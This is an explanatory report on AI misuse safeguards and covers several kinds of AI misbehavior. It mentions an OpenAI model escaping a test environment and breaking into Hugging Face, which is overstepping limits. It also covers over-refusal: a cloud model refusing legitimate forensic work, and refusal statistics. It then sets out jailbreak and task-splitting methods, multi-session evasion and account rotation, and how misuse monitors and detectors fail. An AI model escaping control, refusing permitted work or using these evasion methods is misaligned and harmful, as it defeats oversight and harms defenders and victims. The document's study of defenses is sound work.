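In August, Anthropic greatly reduced Fable 5's false alarms, but only for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, in more detail. This works when harmless questions differ in content from dangerous ones. It would help less with requests to fix code, where the harmless and harmful versions can be identical. The announcement gives no figure for security requests.

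### A severity scale

Software companies have a common system for rating the severity of software flaws, but AI companies have none for jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores for four things:

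- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

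If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise. For example, they might raise it if a jailbreak exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same result today would get a rating of CJS-0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

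On this scale, the Amazon finding would probably also be CJS-0. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. But this assessment covers only what the researchers obtained from code with known or planted flaws. A bypass would matter most for code with a flaw that only Fable 5 could find, and the assessment doesn't establish how much the same request would yield in that case.

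Another weakness of the scale is that ratings will tend to fall as widely available models improve, even if attackers can do more damage with all of them. The scale measures how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, which is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it doesn't measure the total danger.

### The government, Anthropic and the defenders

An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, though most other accounts name Fable 5 as the model. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

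In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also complained that Anthropic did not take requests to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

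The two sides also disagreed about what the bypass unlocked. Officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's account both contradict this and are more specific than the officials' claim. But neither is fully independent evidence, because Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose to show Moussouris the report.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no provider can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later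 told Congress that no other agencies had conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

More than a hundred security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group. They argued that defenders needed Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. Moussouris wrote that colleagues who objected to the controls had not read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence about what defenders need than about the bypass.

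Lifting the controls did not satisfy Moussouris, because the new classifier blocks more of the work she wanted to protect. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that attackers can use foreign and openly available models, while defenders who trigger the safeguards have to use a weaker one.

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) gives an example of the cost from another company's systems. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, but it refused to do the forensic work. Switching to an open model, GLM-5.2, delayed the response. Bianco notes that most organizations lack the expertise to make such a switch in an emergency.

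Some attackers use closed models. The logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers came from tools that included Claude Code. Safeguards on closed models can therefore still hinder attackers, even if a determined group can switch to other models.

### Checking the user instead of the prompt

A user's claim to have permission, like those in the Talos logs, is poor evidence because anyone can type it. Anthropic says in its follow-up post that legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorization. A provider can check both before the user sends a prompt.

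Such checks change the probability that a request is harmful even when its text stays the same. In the earlier example, one in 200 senders (0.5%) was an attacker, and the provider blocked any request whose probability of harm was above 0.1%. If only one in 10,000 verified security professionals sending the same request is an attacker, the probability is 0.01%, and the provider can answer it.

Anthropic has expanded this kind of access since the dispute. Its Cyber Verification Program at first gave vetted organizations weaker safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the program introduced three levels of access on October 6, which include Mythos 5.1, and security teams apply for a level based on their work. Anthropic still keeps public and restricted versions separate. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same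 underlying model, with Mythos 5.2 available only to vetted organizations.

OpenAI has a similar program. *Claude Mythos vs GPT-5.5-Cyber*, a guide for defenders, reports that the program requires proof of identity and a statement from the user's organization. Even verified users can't get help with stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems. These blocks are useful because a verified employee can turn dishonest, and an attacker can steal a verified account.

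Another option is to let people use the model's results without letting them write prompts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask it to write an exploit, so there is no need to judge the wording of a request. But the list could help an attacker who submitted someone else's code. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that customers own, and a person has to approve each fix.

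Verification also gives AI companies much influence over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to the strongest models as a new source of competitive advantage in security. Moussouris expects that most organizations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them, and would then have to rely on the public model, which can mistake their repairs for an attack.

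## Misuse spread over many turns and requests

A provider can learn about a user from an identity check and from the user's other requests. Those requests matter most when no single one reveals the user's purpose. A user can hide a harmful purpose by approaching it gradually in conversation, dividing a task into parts that look harmless, or spreading an operation over many sessions, agents or accounts.

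### What one message reveals

In an escalating conversation, the user starts with harmless questions and goes slightly further each time, building on the model's earlier replies. The last message may be something like "now make it more specific", which means nothing without the earlier messages. A check that covers the whole conversation can still misclassify it, as Google DeepMind's probe for Gemini often did.

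When a user divides a harmful task, every message can be an ordinary request. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 253 harmful agent tasks, each split into an average of six subtasks. The split is meant to separate the capability from the specific details that make the task harmful. Writing a password-reset email is normal office work, for example, and so is looking up someone's address. Three guard models checked each subtask on its own to test whether it looked harmless.

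When an operation runs over many sessions, each session shows only part of it, and sometimes even a complete conversation contains nothing suspicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps, and advertised the apps as fully human. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. The fraud was in what the company told its customers, which didn't appear in the conversations.

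*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguishes defenses by whether they observe one turn, one session, or several linked sessions. It concludes that checks on single turns can't be sufficient, however good the classifier is.

### Success rates in one turn and in several

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, a security vendor. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and then attacked it in conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the replies. These are some of the attack success rates:

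| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

A low single-turn rate did not guarantee a low multi-turn rate. But all three Amazon Nova models did better in conversations, which suggests that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. They also seem to have covered different topics. For instance, the single prompts included profanity and specialized advice, while the conversations included murder and bomb threats.

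An attacker in a conversation also gets more than one try. If ten independent prompts each had GPT-5.4's single-turn success rate, at least one would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0274)^{10} \approx 0.24,$$

which is almost exactly the model's multi-turn rate. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has refused a request once will tend to refuse it again. Still, some of the gap may come from the number of tries. Li and colleagues compared the two explanations in controlled tests of several attacks, and found evidence that the deliberate ordering of requests matters more than extra queries or a longer context.

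Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that products add around them. Each multi-turn rate comes from only about 97 conversations. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the several attacks in each conversation as independent. Cisco has a commercial interest in the result, since it argues that companies need protection outside the model and sells a product that provides that protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

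Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, made a cleaner comparison by using the same tasks throughout. They divided two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon, into parts and gave these to nine models in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions, each with a fresh agent. An attack counted as successful if the combined results met at least half of a list of criteria. The average success rate was 18.7% for the single prompt, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures in separate sessions.

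Dividing the task did not help much against GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two projects are too few to establish a general rate, and the scoring was imperfect. The judge recorded Claude Haiku 4.5 as producing an email free of sample text in 11.7% of the phishing runs, although the model never wrote a phishing email in those runs.

### Two espionage campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which attackers targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a system that divided each attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defenses. Claude did an estimated 80–90%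 of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 because its attack was sustained, not because of any particular message. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the attack, banning accounts as it found them. At the attack's peak, the system made several requests per second. Anthropic cites this rate as proof that no person was typing the requests, and a provider can measure it without reading any text. The rate would be weaker evidence now that many legitimate agents also work at that speed.

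The September 2026 report covers a similar operation against about 50 organizations, run by Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them university students. A lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. The group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each new session could continue from an earlier one. Anthropic does not explain what first exposed the group. The saved records could also have helped investigators link the sessions, because the same targets and instructions would appear in many of them.

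Other cases in the report began with more ordinary clues. An outside research group tipped Anthropic off about a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. In another, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering a virus in dangerous ways. The proposal named a military institute, so investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. A check on one request can therefore still prompt a useful investigation, even if it reveals only a small part of the operation.

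### Finding a divided task in one conversation

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much better a monitor performs when it reads the whole conversation. They used 582 harmful tasks that earlier researchers had split into 3 to 13 requests each, and 583 harmless tasks. A Gemma model acted as the agent and simulated the results of its tool calls. The monitors were language models that scored how suspicious the conversation was as it progressed, and the table shows results with Gemma as the monitor too.

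A monitor also has to stop an agent at the right time. Pramod and colleagues counted the first alarm as well timed if it came after the agent had committed to something harmful but no later than the tool call that achieved the user's goal. All the results are for monitors allowed to raise false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First alarm well timed | Cost |
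|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 1 call per agent message |
| Whole conversation, judging the requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% | 1 call per message |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 1 call per agent message |
| Quotes that another model call selects from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 2 calls per agent message |

Monitoring the whole conversation cut the share of missed attacks from about 22% to 4–7%. The monitor that read only the current message still did surprisingly well, probably because the attacks were imperfectly split across requests. In many conversations, the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the end.

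Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The timing figures are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that worked best on the test data. Choosing it on separate data lowered the figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

The monitors that judge actions also work on prompt injections. The one that judged the agent's latest action separated harmful from harmless runs almost perfectly, while the monitor that judged the requests together was barely better than chance.

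Judging every agent message in a long conversation takes many model calls. If the agent wrote half of 70 messages, the monitor produces 35 scores. Pramod and colleagues averaged five answers for each score, which makes 175 calls. A monitor that reads the whole conversation also has much more text to process in each call, unless it can reuse cached computation.

Monitors had trouble with refusals. When the agent refused as soon as the task became harmful, most of the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of the conversations. There is no point in stopping an agent that has already refused, but a provider that keeps a record of each account might want to know about the request, since a user who repeatedly makes requests that the model refuses is more suspicious than one who does so once.

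A single model wrote all the conversations, and none of the users tried to evade the monitors, so real attacks may be harder to detect.

### Keeping a record of each user

To connect separate sessions, a provider has to keep some record of each. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses the term "stateful defense" for a system that keeps a user's past requests and the replies to them, and blocks the user if the accumulated evidence points to misuse. Keeping and rereading everything takes a lot of storage and compute, so some designs keep only a summary, a few suspicious messages or a running score.

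Isak and Dressman argue against a single score, because a provider can't know in advance which harmless-looking result will become part of something harmful. Their detector, Magnet, instead keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that an attack requires. After each session $j$, a language model reads the main model's output and fills in a list $v_j$, with a 1 for every component that the output contains and a 0 for the rest. The user's inventory combines all the lists:

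$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

where $\lor$ means that a component counts as present if it appeared in at least one session. Suppose phishing requires a login page, an email template and instructions for hosting the page. A session that produces the login page gives (1, 0, 0), an unrelated session gives (0, 0, 0), and one that produces the template gives (0, 1, 0). The inventory is then (1, 1, 0), or two components out of three. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components, and the provider decides how large.

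Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a detector that judges each session separately and with another that keeps only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history. They used 336 test cases, apparently half attacks and half harmless. The false-alarm rates below follow from the paper's other figures.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 1.8% |
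| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 4.2% |
| Magnet's inventory | 75.0% | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions. Magnet caught about five more of the 168 attacks than the 20-message detector did, a difference that could easily be chance.

Repetition should be less effective against Magnet, since a second copy of a component doesn't change the inventory. In another test, Isak and Dressman copied one session's messages up to 25 times to push the other evidence out of the 20-message summary. The success rate of the detector that uses this summary fell from 59% to 43%, though it did not fall with 5 to 15 copies. Magnet's varied between 62% and 73%, which gives an idea of how noisy the test is, since repetition alone can't remove anything from an inventory.

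Magnet reads each session's output once and stores only a short list for each user, so the compute it needs for each new session doesn't grow with the number of earlier sessions. Isak and Dressman call its token use moderate. However, Magnet can find only attacks whose components an expert has already listed.

An inventory that keeps every entry could also flag innocent users, a problem the experiment did not measure. A web developer may write a login page in March, an email template in June and hosting instructions in October, all for honest clients. The longer people use the service, the more components they collect. A provider could delete entries after some time, but then an attacker could evade the system by working slowly.

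### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many companies want the provider to keep none of their data. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the provider checks each request and then discards it, so it can't compare requests later. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring these customers to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted to use its most capable models.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, a pattern visible only across requests. By default, Anthropic's staff could not read stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could in certain cases, such as after an automated system flagged something. A log recorded each access.

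According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, many regulated businesses, such as banks, healthcare providers and law firms, still could not adopt the models because storing their data would violate privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In September, Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which went into public beta in November.

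Under EFS, the customer stores its prompts and replies in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for stolen login details and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, and the customer's security team decides how to respond. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or replies and that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google runs the safeguards.

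If an agent reads a file of passwords in one session and emails them to a stranger in another, a system that reads both sessions can connect the two steps. The company's security team can then find out whether an attacker was using an employee's account, an employee was stealing data, or the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

EFS improves privacy, but the content isn't entirely private because a provider's software still reads it. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays for any storage in its own cloud account, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Having its own staff review alerts may be an advantage in law or medicine, where only certain people may see a file. Those staff may also know whether a suspicious request was part of an approved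 project.

EFS relies on the customer being honest. If the customer is misusing the model, the alert goes to the people responsible, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* does not explain what happens if they ignore it. In August, OpenAI was testing a system that, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), keeps conversations private but sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI would so learn of a problem even if the customer did nothing.

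Misuse spread across customers may also be hard to connect if each customer holds its own data under its own keys. An attacker with stolen access to three companies could leave a third of the evidence with each. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is too early to judge how well EFS works even within one company.

### False accusations and new accounts

Flagging a user can have worse consequences than blocking a message, because the user may lose their account. Because attackers are rare, most flagged users would be innocent, about 98% if one user in 1,000 is an attacker and the detector does as well as Magnet did in its test. The false-alarm rate for ordinary users might be lower than in the test, since some of the test's harmless cases were failed attacks. Even so, an alarm justifies review by a person rather than an automatic ban.

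The account holder may not be the person who made the requests. Anthropic's September report describes a political hacker who used only stolen access keys for a month, mixing his traffic with that of the keys' owners. In another case, one account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A detector that combined their requests would have treated them all as one person. The same could happen in a large company where one employee writes login pages and another writes customer emails.

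People who intend harm can open new accounts after a ban. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform in May, but the platform's operator regained access within days and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Alibaba, which was copying Claude's abilities, but Alibaba quickly switched to another set.

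Isak and Dressman tested Magnet only against attackers who kept the same user ID. They suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices or internet addresses, which are harder to change. That would require collecting more information about all users, and people who share an office connection could all come under suspicion. Anthropic already uses technical data to connect accounts to organizations, and it can require users it suspects to prove their identity. These checks make new accounts harder to open, but they don't stop someone who has stolen a verified account.

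Switching providers is harder to detect, because each company has only its own records. If Claude would refuse a request, the biology platform automatically sent it to a competitor's model, and the dating-app company used different providers' models for conversations, suggested replies and pictures. An attacker could also divide a task and send each part to whichever model was least likely to refuse it. Isak and Dressman did not test this strategy but expect it to be more successful. After an investigation, Anthropic shares its findings with other AI companies, which can help them find the rest of an operation, but by then the attacker may already have what they wanted.

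## Safety checks on models that reason at length

Account records help a provider recognize misuse only after a user has sent several requests. A model that reasons at length may recognize it within a single request, because it can work out what the request means and whether a policy allows it before answering. Guard models can reason in the same way. But reasoning produces more text, which the provider may need to check.

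### Reasoning about a safety policy

Earlier safety training mostly gave models examples of good behavior and left them to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train a reasoning model on the rules themselves.

OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave the model requests along with the relevant parts of its safety policy, and the model reasoned about the policy and answered. A reward model, which was also given the policy, filtered out poor results. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall the policy by itself. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its answers.

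In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take untraceable payments for a porn site so that the police can't find him. He writes the question in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model, o1, decodes the question in its reasoning, recalls the policy on helping with wrongdoing and refuses.

OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. But o1 differed from these models in its general training and ability, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policy reasoning contributed. OpenAI later used the method for its main reasoning models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

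Other researchers adapted the idea to open models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists several training sets of safety reasoning, including STAR-1, which has 1,000 examples. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested STAR-1 and eight other defenses on four open reasoning models. They chose hard prompts, so the error rates are high even without a defense. These are some of the results for two of the models:

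| Defense | Qwen3-8B: harmful requests answered | Qwen3-8B: harmless requests refused | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful requests answered | GPT-OSS-20B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| Safety reminder at the start of the reasoning | 68.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| Training on STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| Training on the model's own safety reasoning (ThinkSafe) | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |

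The defenses in the table mostly changed how readily the models refused requests, not how well they distinguished harmful ones from harmless ones. STAR-1 made Qwen refuse far more requests of both kinds and made GPT-OSS refuse far fewer.

Copying safety reasoning from one model to another also leaves some of the old behavior in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on reasoning written by seven stronger ones. When a trained model answered a prompt unsafely, it often answered the same prompt safely in most of eight tries. Its internal activations for unsafe answers were closer to those of the model before safety training.

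Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight answers and kept the one least like the original model. This reduced attack success rates by 28–35% on three benchmarks, but lowered scores by about 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. The model also has to write several answers to each prompt, which was SmoothLLM's main drawback, and each answer now includes long reasoning.

### The same models with reasoning on and off

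Long reasoning can also weaken refusals, because a model may identify a request as harmful and then reason its way to a harmless interpretation. Some open models can answer with or without reasoning, so researchers can measure the overall effect within a single model.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 52.8% for the smallest model, 31.7% to 40.8% for the next, 16.4% to 18.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest, with 8 billion parameters.

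Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared ten models with both modes. They counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was unsafe, which makes reasoning look worse than it does when only the answer counts. Their results for four of the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests that includes jailbreaks, show the difference:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, unsafe answer | Reasoning on, unsafe reasoning or answer |
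|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

By the stricter count, reasoning tripled the rate for Qwen3-32B but only doubled its rate of unsafe answers. On average, unsafe answers rose by 1.5 percentage points, and GLM-4.5-Air gave fewer of them with reasoning on.

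Reasoning tended to help GLM-4.5-Air, Seed-OSS and the two GPT-OSS models resist jailbreaks, but it tended to make openPangu and most of the Qwen3 models more vulnerable. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* also found that Qwen3-8B's rate of safe replies fell from 75.6% without reasoning to 52.0% with it. Reasoning helped more consistently against attackers who could write the beginning of the model's reply, which some services allow. GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful responses to up to 35.2% of AdvBench requests under this kind of attack without reasoning, and to none with it.

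Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The majority decision to refuse or comply was the same in both settings for 70–97% of prompts. When it differed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3 and Phi-4 tended to comply more often with both harmless and harmful requests when reasoning was on. GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both, so none of the four models improved on both kinds of request.

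The decision whether to refuse also seems to come early. A simple probe on the model's activations at the first token of reasoning predicted refusal with 76–88% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. In 15–34% of runs, the reasoning text switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and toward compliance, but 71–92% of these switches had no significant effect on the outcome.

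Turning reasoning on is not a dependable defense against misuse, at least for open models of this size. In most of these comparisons, it made Qwen3 slightly or moderately less safe. GPT-OSS is the main counterexample, which suggests that reasoning can help if models are trained to use it well for safety, though the tests don't isolate the effect of that training. There is less evidence on large closed models, but in Conley and Chang's tests, Grok 4.1 Fast resisted attacks better with reasoning on, especially in long conversations, where attacks succeeded half as often.

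### Consistency training

If a model largely decides whether to refuse before it writes any reasoning, a defender could try to improve that early decision. One way is consistency training, which teaches a model to treat a disguised request like the plain version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested it on ordinary chat models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Shah, Brinkmann and Angell extended it to five reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026).

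Each training example has a clean prompt, such as a plain harmful request, and a wrapped prompt, which is the same request in a persuasive disguise. The output version of the method, called BCT, records the original model's full response to the clean prompt, including its reasoning, and trains the model to write the same response to the wrapped prompt.

The activation version, ACT, doesn't train on the response at all. It compares the activations that the two prompts produce and minimizes

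$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \left\| h_{\theta}(p_{\text{wrapped}})[\ell,t] - h_{\text{original}}(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t] \right\|^2\right],$$

where $h[\ell,t]$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters in training. If the activations were (2, −1) for the clean prompt and (5, 1) for the wrapped one, the squared distance would be $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$, and training would try to reduce it.

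The sum covers every layer but only about six tokens, the markers at the end of the prompt that close the user's message and open the model's reasoning. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not written anything. A second term in the objective keeps the activations for harmless prompts close to their original values, so that the model doesn't change more than necessary.

Shah and colleagues trained each model on about 100 pairs of harmful prompts and 100 harmless instructions. For the adaptive test, they trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each request, and one success was enough. They measured the loss of ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

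| Model | Adaptive attack success: no defense | ACT | BCT | MMLU: no defense | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 80.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 60.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 69.6% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 75.9% | 70.1% | 73.5% |

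ACT was at least as robust as BCT on every model, but it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 5 points, compared with 1.7 for BCT. Fixed jailbreaks were a less accurate test of robustness. BCT stopped all of them on Phi-4, but the adaptive attacker got past BCT on 10 of the 15 requests the attacker had practiced on, and past ACT on none.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had already decided to comply. ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while BCT models mostly complied. BCT had apparently taught them to pair safe reasoning with safe answers, so unsafe reasoning led to unsafe answers. ACT takes effect before the reasoning starts, at about the point where Ri and colleagues could predict the model's decision.

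The method was much weaker against prompt injections. Against Qwen3-8B with ACT, fixed injections worked less than 1% of the time on a standard benchmark, but an adaptive attacker with eight tries succeeded on 59% of test cases. On Gemma, adaptive injections succeeded almost every time with either version. All these tests used single exchanges, so they don't show how an agent with tools would perform.

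MMLU also doesn't measure over-refusal. One of the paper's wrapped prompts comes from a supposed chemistry professor preparing a lab safety lesson, and the training pairs it with a plain request for instructions on making explosives. A real professor might send a very similar prompt, so training the model to ignore the stated purpose may make it refuse legitimate questions. Shah and colleagues' test of harmless instructions wouldn't reveal this. They also note that an attacker with access to the model's parameters might get past the defense.

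The strong result for ACT still needs confirmation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares four versions of consistency training on other models but does not test ACT on jailbreaks.

Paraphrasing prompts at run time also aims to keep rewording from changing the model's behavior, but it adds a delay to every prompt and can damage text that has to stay exact. ACT doesn't change the prompt or add to the response time. Its training also takes fairly little compute because it needs no written responses, even for models that reason at length.

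Activation consistency training (ACT) also works on persuasive jailbreaks, which can survive paraphrasing. But a developer can add a paraphraser to a closed model, or remove it, the same day. Consistency training requires access to the model's parameters, and the resulting loss of ability affects every user, including those who never send a suspicious prompt. Consistency training also can't make a model refuse a disguised request if the model already complies with the same request stated plainly.

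### Guard models that reason

A separate guard model can do the policy reasoning without any change to the main model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open models that take a developer's written policy and the text to classify, then reason about the policy before giving a verdict. Llama Guard also reads its categories from the prompt, but it answers without reasoning first. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* points out that a developer using a reasoning guard can change the rules in hours by editing the policy.

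*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the bank Capital One, compares both kinds of guard. It reports average F1 scores across five public safety tests and one test with new policies. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the guard flags.

| Guard | Average F1 | Delay per check | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
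| Llama Guard 3 | 74.6% | 0.8 s | 3 |
| WildGuard | 78.7% | 1.4 s | 21 |
| DynaGuard, no reasoning | 83.3% | 2.3 s | 58 |
| DynaGuard, reasoning | 83.9% | 6.7 s | 151 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 89.3% | 2.6 s | 116 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning | 89.7% | 11.6 s | 1,069 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning only on hard cases | 90.3% | 7.5 s | 669 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 90.5% | 8.1 s | 199 |
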